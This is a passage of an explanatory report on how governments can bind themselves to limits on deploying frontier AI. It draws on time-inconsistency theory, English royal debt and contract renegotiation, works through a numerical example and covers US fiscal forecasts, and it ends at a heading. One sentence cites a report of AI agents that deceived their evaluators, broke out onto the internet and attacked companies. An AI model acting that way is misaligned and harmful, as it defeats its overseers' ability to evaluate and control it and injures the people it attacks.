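# How governments can bind themselves to limits on deploying frontier AI

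## What it means for a government to bind itself on AI

Governments have begun to limit how companies and public bodies may release or use artificial intelligence, and they have promised further limits. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses and attaches conditions to others. Such limits protect people only while the government keeps them, and the government that made them can usually weaken them. To bind itself, a government has to give up some of that power in advance or ensure that it will lose something by using it. Economists, lawyers and scholars of international relations have worked on this problem for decades in fields such as monetary policy, public contracts and arms control. Writers on AI have only recently taken it up, and they borrow most of their theory from those fields.

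### Frontier AI and deployment limits

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system leaves the frontier when better ones appear. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that such a system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and that five to ten American firms are producing them.

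A law needs a more precise test than "most capable", and a good one is hard to find. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (a count of arithmetic steps) and cost at least $100 million in computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a threshold on training computation covers some models it shouldn't and misses others it should. As computing gets cheaper, models well behind the frontier will exceed the threshold. Meanwhile o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below it. Models of that type do better when they get more computing time to work on an answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply the law to companies, such as those whose yearly spending on AI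 research exceeds a certain amount.

The choice of test matters for self-binding because whoever controls the definition controls which systems the limit covers. A government can keep every duty in place and still exempt a system from all of them by changing the definition. Definitions are also still changing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told the US government to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days.

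A deployment limit is a rule that forbids, delays or conditions the release or use of an AI system. Recent EU bans, for example, cover systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or material depicting child sexual abuse, and apply from 2 December 2026. The Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS, explains in its *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the bans prohibit placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A rule only against placing a system on the market would leave a developer free to run it in-house. The bans address narrow harms, not frontier AI as such, but the same three prohibitions would work for a frontier model.

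Governments can control deployment separately from training, the process that produces a model. By the time of deployment there is a finished system to test, and a government can allow it for some users or purposes and refuse it for others. A developer can also hold back a finished model, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* (2026). The same report describes AI agents that deceived their evaluators, broke out onto the internet and attacked companies, so a rule that first applies at public release may come too late for some harms. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility of models that keep learning after deployment, which could further blur the boundary between the two stages. They also expect developers to hand much of their own research to models, a use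 that outsiders never see. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone who copied them keeps them, so a government that relaxes a limit for a month may be unable to restore it.

### Commitment, relaxation, reneging and renegotiation

For a government that wants to bind itself, a commitment is most usefully defined as a pledge about future action that comes with an attempt to remove or penalise the option of acting otherwise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could assure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, uses the word more broadly. There it means a pledge to carry out, or not carry out, some future action, which is roughly its meaning in ordinary speech. Under the narrower definition,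 a minister who announces that a model will stay off the market until testers have cleared it has only described a plan. The plan becomes a commitment if the ministry also signs an agreement under which it loses money for allowing an early release.

Patell and Guest borrow two ideas from international relations that match the two halves of this definition. "Tying hands" means adding negative consequences that a government faces only if it breaks its pledge. What they call a foreclosure guarantee is an action that makes breaking the pledge difficult or impossible. Foreclosure will be rare for deployment limits, because a state that can write a rule can nearly always replace it. Most practical methods therefore rely on tying hands.

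Relaxation means any weakening of a limit. Suppose a government has promised that no company may release a certain class of model before an outside evaluator has tested it. The government could repeal the rule, postpone its start, shrink the class of models, or grant one company a waiver. It could also keep the rule but stop checking compliance, which is the hardest kind of relaxation for outsiders to notice. The term is neutral, since relaxing the rule would be sensible if the tests turned out to be useless.

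A government reneges when it relaxes a limit without the consent of those to whom it promised the limit. Its reneging cost is everything it loses by breaking the pledge, including penalties, reputation and votes. A government renegotiates when it changes the limit with the consent of the parties who could have enforced it. The two are easy to tell apart when the government made the promise to one company or one foreign state, which can agree or refuse, but much harder when it made the promise to the public. A parliament that weakens its own statute can fairly claim to act for the people the statute protects, and its majority will describe the vote as a revision that the public's representatives approved. Someone who relied on the old rule and lost the vote will see a broken promise. Neither description is obviously wrong, which is one reason governments can relax limits on AI without admitting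 that they have broken a promise.

### Binding, enforceable and credible

A limit is binding in law if it creates a legal duty. It is enforceable if some person or body can detect a breach and impose consequences for it. It is credible if the people it addresses believe the government will keep it, because doing so will still be the government's better choice when it has to decide whether to comply. People tend to conflate these properties in public debate, assuming that signing an agreement or passing a statute secures all three.

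A limit on AI can easily be legally binding but not credible, or the reverse. President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but no court can hold them to it because it lacks the force of law or of an executive order. EU lawmakers set a binding start date of 2 August 2026 for the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems, then moved it to December 2027 through an amendment that, the National Law Review reports, took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Trump and the Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to the US treasury secretary in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Nobody could sue over that oral understanding, but each leader might believe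 the other because neither has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a war by itself.

A legal duty can also take effect before the regulator can fine those who breach it. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content, among other things. The European Commission gained the power to fine them only a year later, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

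Enforcement depends on wording as much as on powers. Connor Martin was deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates security agreements with companies. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026) that the law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He says a government lawyer would strike out the words "believe" and "should" because no one could ever show that a signatory had broken a promise phrased that way. The standard comes from investment screening, where the government polices a company. It applies just as well to a government's own promises, but someone other than the government must then police them.

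Credibility is harder to pin down because it concerns beliefs about a future choice. Game theorists call a commitment credible when it would be rational to keep it at the moment of decision. Patell and Guest point out that, in practice, a rival may believe a pledge that fails this test. They also treat credibility as a matter of degree. A state that already doubts whether the United States could or would use AI against it needs less reassurance than one that is certain it could and would, and it may need to trust the pledge only until it expects to catch up. The same reasoning applies to domestic deployment limits. A company deciding whether to spend two years on safety testing needs good reason to think that the limit will still apply to it and its competitors when the two years are over, even if it might be lifted later.

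Legal force and enforcement make a government's pledge more credible because the government loses more by breaking it. They are not enough if the government would gain even more than it loses. A pledge can be credible without them if the government has no wish to break it, but then the pledge also changes very little.

### Who receives the promise, and whom the limit restrains

A government can owe a deployment limit to its own public, to AI developers or to other governments. The public is the usual recipient, since most limits exist to protect it. Developers also have an interest, because a company that holds back a model falls behind if its rivals release theirs. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for slowing the development of new models, and Nautilus reports that he thought the most effective way was to regulate all the frontier companies based in the United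 States. A company in that position wants the government to promise to hold everyone to the same rule. It may also want a promise that the rule will not tighten after it has invested. Other governments want assurance that their own restraint will not give a rival an advantage.

A government can promise the same limit to several parties, and consent from one does not release it from its promise to the others. If a developer requests a waiver, granting it may still break the government's promise to the public or to the developer's competitors.

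The recipients also differ in what they can do about a breach. Voters can remove a government that breaks a promise to them, if they notice and care enough. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. A government therefore cannot rely heavily on its own electorate to make its promises credible to a foreign state.

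A limit can restrain private developers or the government's own agencies, such as the armed forces and the police. The AI Act's high-risk list covers both, including recruitment and credit assessment as well as law enforcement and migration. When a limit restrains companies, the government enforces it, and the danger is that it stops doing so. A limit on the state's own agencies is harder to enforce, because the officials who would investigate a breach may answer to the same leaders who ordered it. Enforcement then has to come from courts, legislators, suppliers or other states.

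Foreign governments may not distinguish between a country's AI companies and its government. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at Go. The research found that Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest also note that the US government has already awarded contracts for military uses of AI to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A promise that covered only the armed forces, and not the companies, would probably do little to reassure a rival.

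### The instruments, from easiest to hardest to undo

Governments can set limits in several legal and political forms. The table lists these forms roughly in order of how hard they are to undo, and uses American procedure as the example where countries differ.

| Instrument | Who can undo it, and how |
|---|---|
| Statement | The leader or government that made it, by issuing a different one or by no longer mentioning it |
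| Executive order | The president in office, by signing another order |
| Regulation (a rule made by an agency) | The agency, usually after inviting public comment and giving reasons that a court can review |
| Statute | The legislature, by passing an amendment or repeal, which in the United States also needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto |
| Contract | Both parties by agreement, or the government alone if it accepts the legal consequences, which may include compensation |
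| Constitutional rule | In the United States, normally two-thirds of both houses of Congress together with three-quarters of the states |
| Treaty | All the parties together, if they want to change its terms; one party alone, if the treaty lets it withdraw by giving notice |

The AI Act counts as a statute, although the EU calls this type of law a "regulation". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree to any change to it, as they did for the 2026 delay.

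Governments can let a statement lapse without withdrawing it, just by moving on to other subjects. In 2023 the G7 group of wealthy democracies produced a code of conduct that asked AI developers, among other things, to test for biological threats. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that the group's 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety".

Treaties come last in the order because rewriting one takes the consent of every party, but their placement is the most doubtful because leaving one can be quick. Kraus lists the Paris climate agreement and the Open Skies Treaty among the arrangements that Trump left or moved to leave in his first term. If a president can withdraw from a treaty on his own authority, it may bind him less firmly than a statute that he needs Congress to change.

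The ranking also measures only how hard each instrument is to undo. A government can leave an instrument in place and still avoid its limits by granting waivers or not enforcing them. An unenforced statute restrains a developer less than an executive order that officials take seriously.

Legal instruments that are harder to repeal are also harder to correct, which is a particular drawback for AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any fixed technical threshold to become outdated as frontier systems change, unless someone updates it often. If a legislature writes the threshold into a statute, it is harder to relax quietly but will soon be out of date. If the legislature lets an agency adjust the threshold instead, the rule can keep pace with the technology, but the agency can also loosen it.

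## Why sincere promises fail: time inconsistency and renegotiation

A government can announce a deployment limit in good faith and relax it two years later, even with the same ministers in office. In the 1970s, economists working on inflation and taxes explained how this happens. Contract theory explains why a written penalty doesn't always prevent it. Of the writers discussed below, only Patell and Guest had AI in mind, so the others' work applies to deployment limits by analogy.

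### Time inconsistency

A policy is time-inconsistent when it is best to announce but no longer best to carry out when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this can happen even to a well-meaning government that knows exactly what effects its actions will have. The background paper for the economics Nobel Prize (2004), which the two men shared, calls this a fundamental problem for many policy decisions and gives tax rates and monetary policy as examples. Their argument has four premises:

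1. Everyone agrees on what the government should aim for, and the aim stays the same over time.
2. People make decisions today partly on the basis of what they expect the government to do later.
3. People can predict something about how the government will choose, though they needn't predict it perfectly.
4. Each time the government has to choose, it picks whatever is best from then on, and treats everything that people have already done as fixed.

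Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if the government chooses it in every period in the way the last premise describes, and expects to keep doing so. They conclude that a consistent policy usually leaves society worse off than the best plan would, judged by the aim everyone shares.

One of their examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once people have, it is best to protect the houses with expensive dams and levees. Even if the government declares that it will never build any, people can see that it will change its mind when there are houses to protect. They build the houses, and the government then pays for the dams. A law against building on the flood plain would have avoided the expense.

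The mathematics is short. Suppose there are two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. When the second period arrives, x₁ has already happened, so the government sets π₂ where

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A planner who fixed both policies at the start would add one more term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

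The extra term is the effect of the later policy on earlier decisions, which people made in anticipation of it. In the flood plain, π₂ is the decision about dams and x₁ is the decision to build a house. By the second period the houses are standing, so the government has no reason to consider how its decision about dams influenced the builders. The two calculations agree only if the extra term is zero, either because expected policy doesn't affect early decisions or because those decisions don't matter to society.

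A government that gives in to the temptation may gain nothing, as happens with inflation. In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected, so the government would like to surprise them. Because people know this, they expect higher inflation, and the country ends up with higher inflation while unemployment stays at its natural rate. The country would have done better if the government had been unable to choose the inflation rate.

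Governments have solved this problem for patents. Once someone has invented something, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but a government that did so would get fewer inventions afterwards. Nobody seriously proposes deciding whether to protect each invention only after it exists. Instead, the law sets the length of protection in advance, balancing the reward for inventing against the cost of a monopoly.

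Kydland and Prescott insist that policymakers in this position consider all the future effects of each decision and are not "stupid or evil". The problem is that no mechanism makes later policymakers consider how their choices affect earlier expectations. Kydland and Prescott make the same point in later work on taxation, where a government that recalculates the best tax plan after the first period, taking past decisions as given, gets a different answer from the original one. The problem doesn't require conflict between social groups either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, says the surprising part of the 1977 result was that it holds even in a society of identical households.

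The flood plain example has a close counterpart in AI. Suppose a government announces that in two years it will forbid the release of any frontier model without a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose also that a company needs most of that time to prepare one. Companies that expect the government to enforce the rule will start work on their safety cases, while those that expect it to give way will spend the money on better models. If most expect it to give way, the deadline will arrive with models finished, customers waiting and hardly any safety cases ready, and postponing the rule may then be the government's best remaining option.

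The analogy applies only when companies have something to prepare, so a ban on a use that nobody invests in beforehand doesn't create this trap. Where preparation matters, the trap is probably worse in AI than on the flood plain, because one householder can't change the government's decision about dams, but one of a handful of frontier developers may know that its own lack of preparation will make the deadline harder to enforce.

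Kydland and Prescott's remedy is to choose rules by comparing how well they work over time. They prefer simple rules, because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also suggest making rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, for example by having Congress pass economic rules that take effect only after two years. Such a delay would remove most of the reward for relaxing an AI limit to get a particular model onto the market, but it would also keep a mistaken limit in force for two years, a long time in this field.

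### How the English Crown became a better borrower

Making a rule hard to change only helps if those in power can't ignore it. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) studied how a country might ensure this, using royal debt in seventeenth-century England as their example. They say a ruler can make his promises credible either by building a record of keeping them or by accepting constraints that prevent him from breaking them. They found that a good record was very seldom enough, largely because rulers sooner or later run short of money.

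A king who borrows has a reason to repay, since he may want to borrow again, and in simple models of repeated dealings that reason is enough. It weakens when he is fighting an expensive war that he might not survive, because future loans then matter much less to him than the money he could keep today. It also weakens when he finds another lender. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

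The Stuart kings had a bad record of repaying loans. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent interest. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They waited until 1628 for their money.

After Parliament removed James II in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament also regained sole authority over new taxes and won the right to audit spending, and the Crown could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. North and Weingast's argument depends on the fact that Parliament represented wealthy people, so those with the most to lose from a default could now veto one.

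They also explain why both sides stuck to the arrangement, as they think the parties to any constitution must. The king knew that Parliament had removed two of his predecessors. In return for its larger role, Parliament gave him enough tax revenue to govern and to fight France, so he had less need to seize anything. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, added a private constraint. The Crown borrowed through the Bank, which would have had to stop paying out if the Crown had stopped paying interest, so a default on old debt would have cut off new money immediately.

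North and Weingast admit that Parliament's motives were no nobler than the king's. They think Parliament behaved better because the Crown now had to propose any grant of public money and Parliament had to approve it, with independent courts as a further check. They cite the growth of government debt, from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, as evidence that lenders noticed the difference.

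Historians and economists have disputed this account ever since, and *Questioning Credible Commitment*, edited by Coffman, Leonard and Neal, is a volume of essays on it. Sussman and Yafeh's working paper *Constitutions and Commitment*, which reuses the title of the article it disputes, finds that the extra interest Britain paid for being a risky borrower stayed high after 1688 and rose over the following decades. Interest rates also moved with wars and political instability for much of the eighteenth century. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, reports a further objection, that the most important reforms came gradually and before 1688. He still defends the revolution as a turning point, but credits a different set of constitutional reforms.

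The disagreement arises partly because North and Weingast rely mainly on how much the government could borrow, while Sussman and Yafeh look at the interest it had to pay. A government with a reliable new source of tax revenue might borrow far more than before and still pay high interest, so the growth in debt is weaker evidence of trust than North and Weingast take it to be.

The political scientist Stasavage tracked interest rates on English government debt and found that the government's credibility kept rising and falling after 1688, depending on which party controlled the institutions that could block a decision. If he is right, requiring the legislature to approve any relaxation of an AI limit protects the limit only while the majority wants it. England's creditors were rich, organised and well represented in Parliament. An AI limit mostly protects the general public, who may not notice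 a relaxation, while the companies that want one can afford to lobby for it.

### Three reasons for breaking a pledge

Stasavage's finding introduces a cause that Kydland and Prescott deliberately left out by assuming that the government's aims never change. Separating the possible causes of broken promises helps because they call for different responses. Suppose a government promises to block the release of any AI system that can hack computers by itself until outside evaluators have tested it, but then lets a company release one untested.

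The incentives may have changed in a foreseeable way. Ministers knew from the start that a release would look more attractive once the product was finished, and it did. This is time inconsistency, and it is a failure because a commitment is meant to hold a government to its limits when that happens.

Alternatively, an election may have brought in a government with different aims, perhaps one that cares more about economic growth and less about hacking. Whether this counts as a failure is a matter of judgement. A company that spent heavily on testing because it trusted the old government has a real grievance. But voters may have wanted the change, and few people think one government should be able to settle policy for all its successors.

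A government may also relax a limit because new evidence has shown that it was wrong. Researchers may have found, for example, that the systems couldn't do what people had feared, or that the tests detected nothing useful. Relaxing the limit is then clearly not a failure, since the ministers who made the promise would have wanted the same change if they had known.

So a rough test for all three cases is whether the people who made the promise, with the aims they had then, would have approved of the relaxation if they had known what the government knows now. They would have approved if the reason was new evidence, but not if it was a foreseeable temptation, because they wanted the limit to survive that. They usually wouldn't have approved if the reason was a change of aims either, though in that case it's reasonable to ask why their wishes should still decide the matter.

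New information can change what people want without showing that their earlier decision was a mistake. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* describes parties who sign a contract partly to share a risk. Once they learn the outcome, they no longer have the same reason to share the risk, and they will probably renegotiate. A householder whose home didn't burn down last year hasn't learned that insurance was a bad idea. Similarly, a government that drops a testing rule because the last three models proved harmless may be mistaking a good outcome for proof that the rule was unnecessary. Such cases are hard to judge, though, because three harmless models are also some evidence about the fourth.

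Any government that relaxes a limit has a motive to say it is responding to evidence. Outsiders can at least check whether the evidence appeared before the pressure to relax the limit, and whether people with nothing to gain from a release found it convincing.

### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest describe two problems similar to foreseeable temptation and changed aims, but more severe. They wrote about American restraint toward rival states, not about deployment limits. Their hardest case is a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let one country get its way indefinitely across all forms of power. They stress that nobody knows whether AI could provide one.

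The first problem is a power shift. A pledge made today has to hold even if the country that made it becomes much more powerful. If AI makes the economy grow enormously, a penalty that would be painful now might become trivial. Damage to the country's reputation may also matter less, because other states normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, and a dominant country might no longer need to deal with them.

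In their model, the pledge holds if V is no larger than m, where V is what an aggressive government would gain by exploiting its advantage and m is the loss it would suffer only if it broke the pledge. A power shift raises V and can also make m matter less to the government.

A type shift is a change in the government's intentions. Game theorists use "type" for the characteristics of a player that others can't observe, here how much the country's leaders would want to exploit their advantage. Standard models keep a player's type fixed, but countries replace their leaders, and leaders who stay can change their minds. Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect American intentions to become more aggressive as the United States nears dominance, following the adage that absolute power corrupts.

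A promise can fail to reassure a rival even when the rival knows that the government making it is sincere. Suppose the rival is certain that the present government is restrained but sees a probability p that it will later turn aggressive and exploit its advantage, in which case the rival would lose L. The rival could avoid that risk by starting a war now, but would then lose c. It stays at peace only if p is no greater than c/L. If it thinks domination would be twenty times as bad as the war, a probability above 5 per cent is enough to make it attack.

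The calculation assumes that an aggressive government would break the pledge. Under Patell and Guest's earlier condition, it would keep the pledge if m were large enough, so a penalty large enough to deter the most aggressive plausible successor would deal with both problems. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to reputation alone could be that large a penalty, and consider others, such as forfeiting assets held in escrow.

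Both problems are milder for a domestic deployment limit. A government with very capable AI still has to answer to its own courts and voters, and a dispute over a waiver is unlikely to lead to war. But the gain from relaxing a limit may still grow as models improve, while a fixed monetary penalty does not. Type shifts are also common in democracies and often follow elections whose dates are known in advance. Kydland and Prescott noted that a change of administration affects people's expectations immediately. A company that expects an election to produce a friendlier government may stop preparing for a rule well before the vote.

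### When everyone prefers to drop the penalty

A government could make relaxing the limit expensive, for instance by signing a contract that requires it to pay if it does so. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, a paper by Fulghieri and Nagarajan from the early 1990s, compares contracts with physical investment as ways for a firm to commit itself. The parties to a contract can easily cancel it if they all come to prefer that, whereas a firm that has invested in new capacity can't undo the investment by agreement.

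Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied contracts meant to influence outsiders. An established firm wants to keep a competitor out of its market, so it signs a contract with its workers that commits it to keep production high even if the competitor enters, which would make entry unprofitable. But if the competitor enters anyway, the firm and its workers would both be better off cutting production and sharing the savings, and nothing stops them from agreeing to do so. The competitor foresees this and enters. Dewatripont finds that the contract does nothing to deter entry as long as the firm and its workers have the same information.

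A contract is renegotiation-proof if the parties with the power to change it will never all prefer to do so at the same time. A penalty for relaxing a deployment limit therefore fails, however large it is, if everyone who could enforce it would rather drop it when it falls due. For example, a government could promise to pay a developer a billion dollars if a limit is relaxed, but a developer that wanted the relaxation would waive the claim.

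Dewatripont also found an exception when the firm or its workers have private information. They may then be unable to agree on a production cut that would help them both, because neither can trust what the other says about it. The original contract survives, and outsiders have reason to believe it. Private information, which usually makes contracts work worse, here helps the parties commit. *Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Kockesen, 2015) extended this work to a wider class of games and identified which contracts with third parties withstand renegotiation when some information is private. In AI, someone who holds a claim against the government might refuse to settle because they can't tell whether officials are exaggerating the benefits of a release. A safety rule that relied on this would be fragile, since a well-informed holder would settle.

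There are good reasons not to solve the problem by forbidding all changes to the contract. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, start from the fact that people writing a contract often can't list everything that might happen. In particular, they may not be able to describe the possible situations precisely enough for a court to verify later which one occurred. They can partly make up for this by agreeing in advance on how to revise the terms.

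Renegotiation would weaken contracts about frontier AI more than most. A court would have much more trouble deciding whether a model was "too dangerous" than whether a company released it before a certain date, and a contract written today can't name abilities that no system has yet. Sensible parties would therefore want to be able to revise the contract, but they could also use a revision to remove the penalty. Whether the limit lasts would depend largely on who has to agree to a revision, and whether that person or body would still want the limit at the time.

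### An illustrative example

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on who holds the claim. Suppose a government has forbidden the release of a class of frontier models. Relaxing the limit today would be worth 10 to the government, in whatever units it uses to compare money, votes and security, and this gain doubles every year. The cost of relaxing it stays constant at 25, which includes both the reneging cost and the harm the government expects to suffer from the release. The government relaxes the limit as soon as the gain exceeds the cost.

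After t years, the gain from relaxing the limit is 10 × 2^t. It equals the loss of 25 when 2^t = 2.5, so t = log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32 years. The government was sincere at the start, when relaxing would have left it 15 worse off, but the limit still fails in the second year.

A contractual penalty of 15 raises the total cost of relaxing to 40 if someone always enforces it. The gain reaches 40 when 2^t = 4, which is after 2 years.

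Suppose instead that the government would owe the penalty to a developer that would profit from relaxing the limit. After 1.32 years, only the penalty deters the government from relaxing it. The developer can remove that deterrent by waiving its claim, and it loses nothing by doing so because it receives no payment while the limit stands. It therefore waives the claim, and the limit lasts 1.32 years, the same as with no penalty.

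In the last arrangement, the government owes the penalty of 15 to a third party that would lose 5 from the relaxation, such as an organisation that would have to defend itself against misuse of the models. If the third party can sell its consent, it will accept any price above 5. The government can afford 5 once its gain reaches 25 + 5 = 30. This happens after 1.58 years, when 2^t = 3, so the penalty of 15 delays the relaxation only as long as a penalty of 5 would.

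| Arrangement | Gain at which the government relaxes | Years the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 25 | log₂ 2.5 = 1.32 |
| Penalty of 15, always enforced | 25 + 15 = 40 | log₂ 4 = 2.00 |
| Penalty of 15, owed to a developer that gains from relaxation | 25 | log₂ 2.5 = 1.32 |
| Penalty of 15, owed to a third party that loses 5 and can sell its consent | 25 + 5 = 30 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 |

The results depend heavily on how fast the gain grows. If it doubled every six months, every figure in the last column would halve. If it rose by a steady 10 a year, the limit would last 1.5 years without a penalty and 3 years with an enforced one. With annual doubling, each extra unit of penalty adds less time. The first 15 adds about eight months, and another 15 would add less than six. For the limit to last five years, the government would have to face a total cost of 320, which requires a penalty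 of 295.

A penalty that grows with the gain works much better. If the government had to give up 80 per cent of whatever it gained, the limit would last 3.64 years. If it had to give up the entire gain, it would never relax the limit. But someone would have to measure the gain, and Moore and Hart's courts can't verify things like gains in votes or security.

The assumption that expected harm stays constant is doubtful, because more capable models could do more damage. Suppose that harm makes up 5 of the 25 and doubles each year along with the gain. The government's gain minus the harm is then 5 × 2^t, which reaches the remaining cost of 20 after 2 years. Rising harm adds as much time as the enforced penalty did, but only if the government itself expects to suffer the harm. A harm of 100 to the public doesn't enter the calculation if the government expects no consequences for itself.

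An election can undo much of this. Suppose that after one year a new government takes office that cares half as much about its reputation and the expected harm, so the cost of 25 falls to 12.5. The gain from relaxing the limit has reached 20 by then, so the new government relaxes it immediately. With an enforced penalty of 15, the total cost would be 27.5, and the limit would last until 1.46 years after the original promise. A money penalty has this advantage over reputation because a new government still has to pay it even if it stops caring what people think.

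If the third party would itself lose 15 or more from a relaxation, it won't sell its consent for less than the penalty of 15, and the limit lasts the full 2 years. Losses above 15 don't make the limit last longer, because the government can relax it and pay the penalty. The limit also lasts 2 years if the law forbids the third party to sell its consent, or if too many people share the claim for anyone to negotiate with them all. But if a developer that would gain 5 from the relaxation can pay the third party, the government no longer has to, and the limit again lasts 1.32 years.

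The example also assumes that the government reneges as soon as it would gain more than it would lose. It might wait longer if it expects the gain to keep doubling. It might also renege before that point if it expects to be voted out at the next election and most of the loss would fall on its successor.

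## Fiscal pressure: how budgets create reasons to relax

In the numerical example above, relaxing the limit was worth an invented 10 to the government. Part of any real gain would be money. Fiscal pressure, the pull on policy from deficits, debt and the need for revenue, makes that part count for more. North and Weingast found that rulers tend to break their promises to lenders when money runs short, and governments that have promised to keep AI systems off the market may behave similarly. The argument has four premises:

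1. Deploying AI improves the government's budget, by raising tax revenue or cutting the cost of what the government provides.
2. The government expects this improvement.
3. A deployment limit delays the improvement or makes it smaller.
4. A government under fiscal pressure gives the lost money more weight than it otherwise would.

If all four premises are true, strained budgets push governments to relax limits on deployment. This pressure depends more on the second premise than on the first, because ministers act on what they expect. A government that wrongly believes AI will rescue its budget has as much reason to relax a limit as one that is right. The first premise still matters, because a mistaken belief can be corrected. Economists have studied AI's effect on budgets, but applying their results to deployment limits is an inference.

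### American forecasts

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a nonpartisan agency that makes forecasts for Congress. CBO (2026) expects the federal deficit to grow from 5.8 per cent of GDP ($1.9 trillion) in 2026 to 6.7 per cent in 2036. Rising interest costs explain much of this growth. Over the same period, it expects federal debt to rise from 101 to 120 per cent of GDP, above the previous record of 106 per cent in 1946.

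These figures already include some growth from AI. CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1 per cent higher than it would be without AI (Bove, 2026, *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*). The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates a slightly larger gain of 1.5 per cent by 2035, rising to nearly 3 per cent by 2055 and 3.7 per cent by 2075 (Knowledge at Wharton).

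CBO expects the government to collect revenue equal to 17.8 per cent of GDP in 2036. If revenue grows in line with output, these gains would bring in roughly 0.18 per cent of GDP for 1 per cent more output, or 0.27 per cent for 1.5 per cent more. Even if all of it went towards reducing the deficit, the extra revenue would cover only about 3 to 4 per cent of the expected shortfall.

Faster growth would help more, though perhaps less than people expect. The Budget Lab at Yale University modelled a boom in which the economy grows by 3.3 per cent a year while workers receive a falling share of national income. This would raise federal revenue in 2030 by $216 billion, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), or about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO expects that year. In Yale's slow-growth scenario, revenue hardly changes.

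The long run looks better because growth compounds. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) describes a CBO scenario in which annual productivity growth is half a percentage point higher than in the main forecast. Debt would reach 113 per cent of GDP in 2055 instead of 156 per cent. An extra half point a year for thirty years raises output by about 16 per cent, far more than CBO expects from AI over the next decade. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings Institution working paper, examines a very large productivity shock that could cut the deficit from about 6 to 2 per cent of GDP. It also describes how AI might limit this relief, including through higher interest rates, longer lives and more defence spending.

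AI could also raise government spending. *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2024) simulated its effects on health care and life expectancy as well as productivity. Cheaper treatment reduces public spending, but people who live longer draw pensions and need care for more years. Depending on which effects dominate, the paper found that the annual deficit in 2044 could be anywhere from 1 per cent of GDP higher to 1.5 per cent lower. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that faster productivity growth would increase the deficit, to 7.9 per cent of GDP instead of 7.2, because it would raise interest rates and health costs. That result depends heavily on how much interest rates respond, and most of the other estimates suggest at least some fiscal relief.

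Job losses might use up much of the gain. In another Yale exercise, described by Fortune (2026), productivity growth of 2.5 per cent a year would slow the rise in debt relative to GDP and eventually reverse it if the government did not support displaced workers. The researchers then added support for each displaced worker, at either the $42,400 the government spends on a retiree or the $5,500 it spends on an unemployed worker. With either level of support, debt was still lower than without AI, but its rise was not completely reversed. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) notes that the team put other people's productivity predictions into a simple model and did not offer the results as forecasts.

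### How growth can leave a larger deficit

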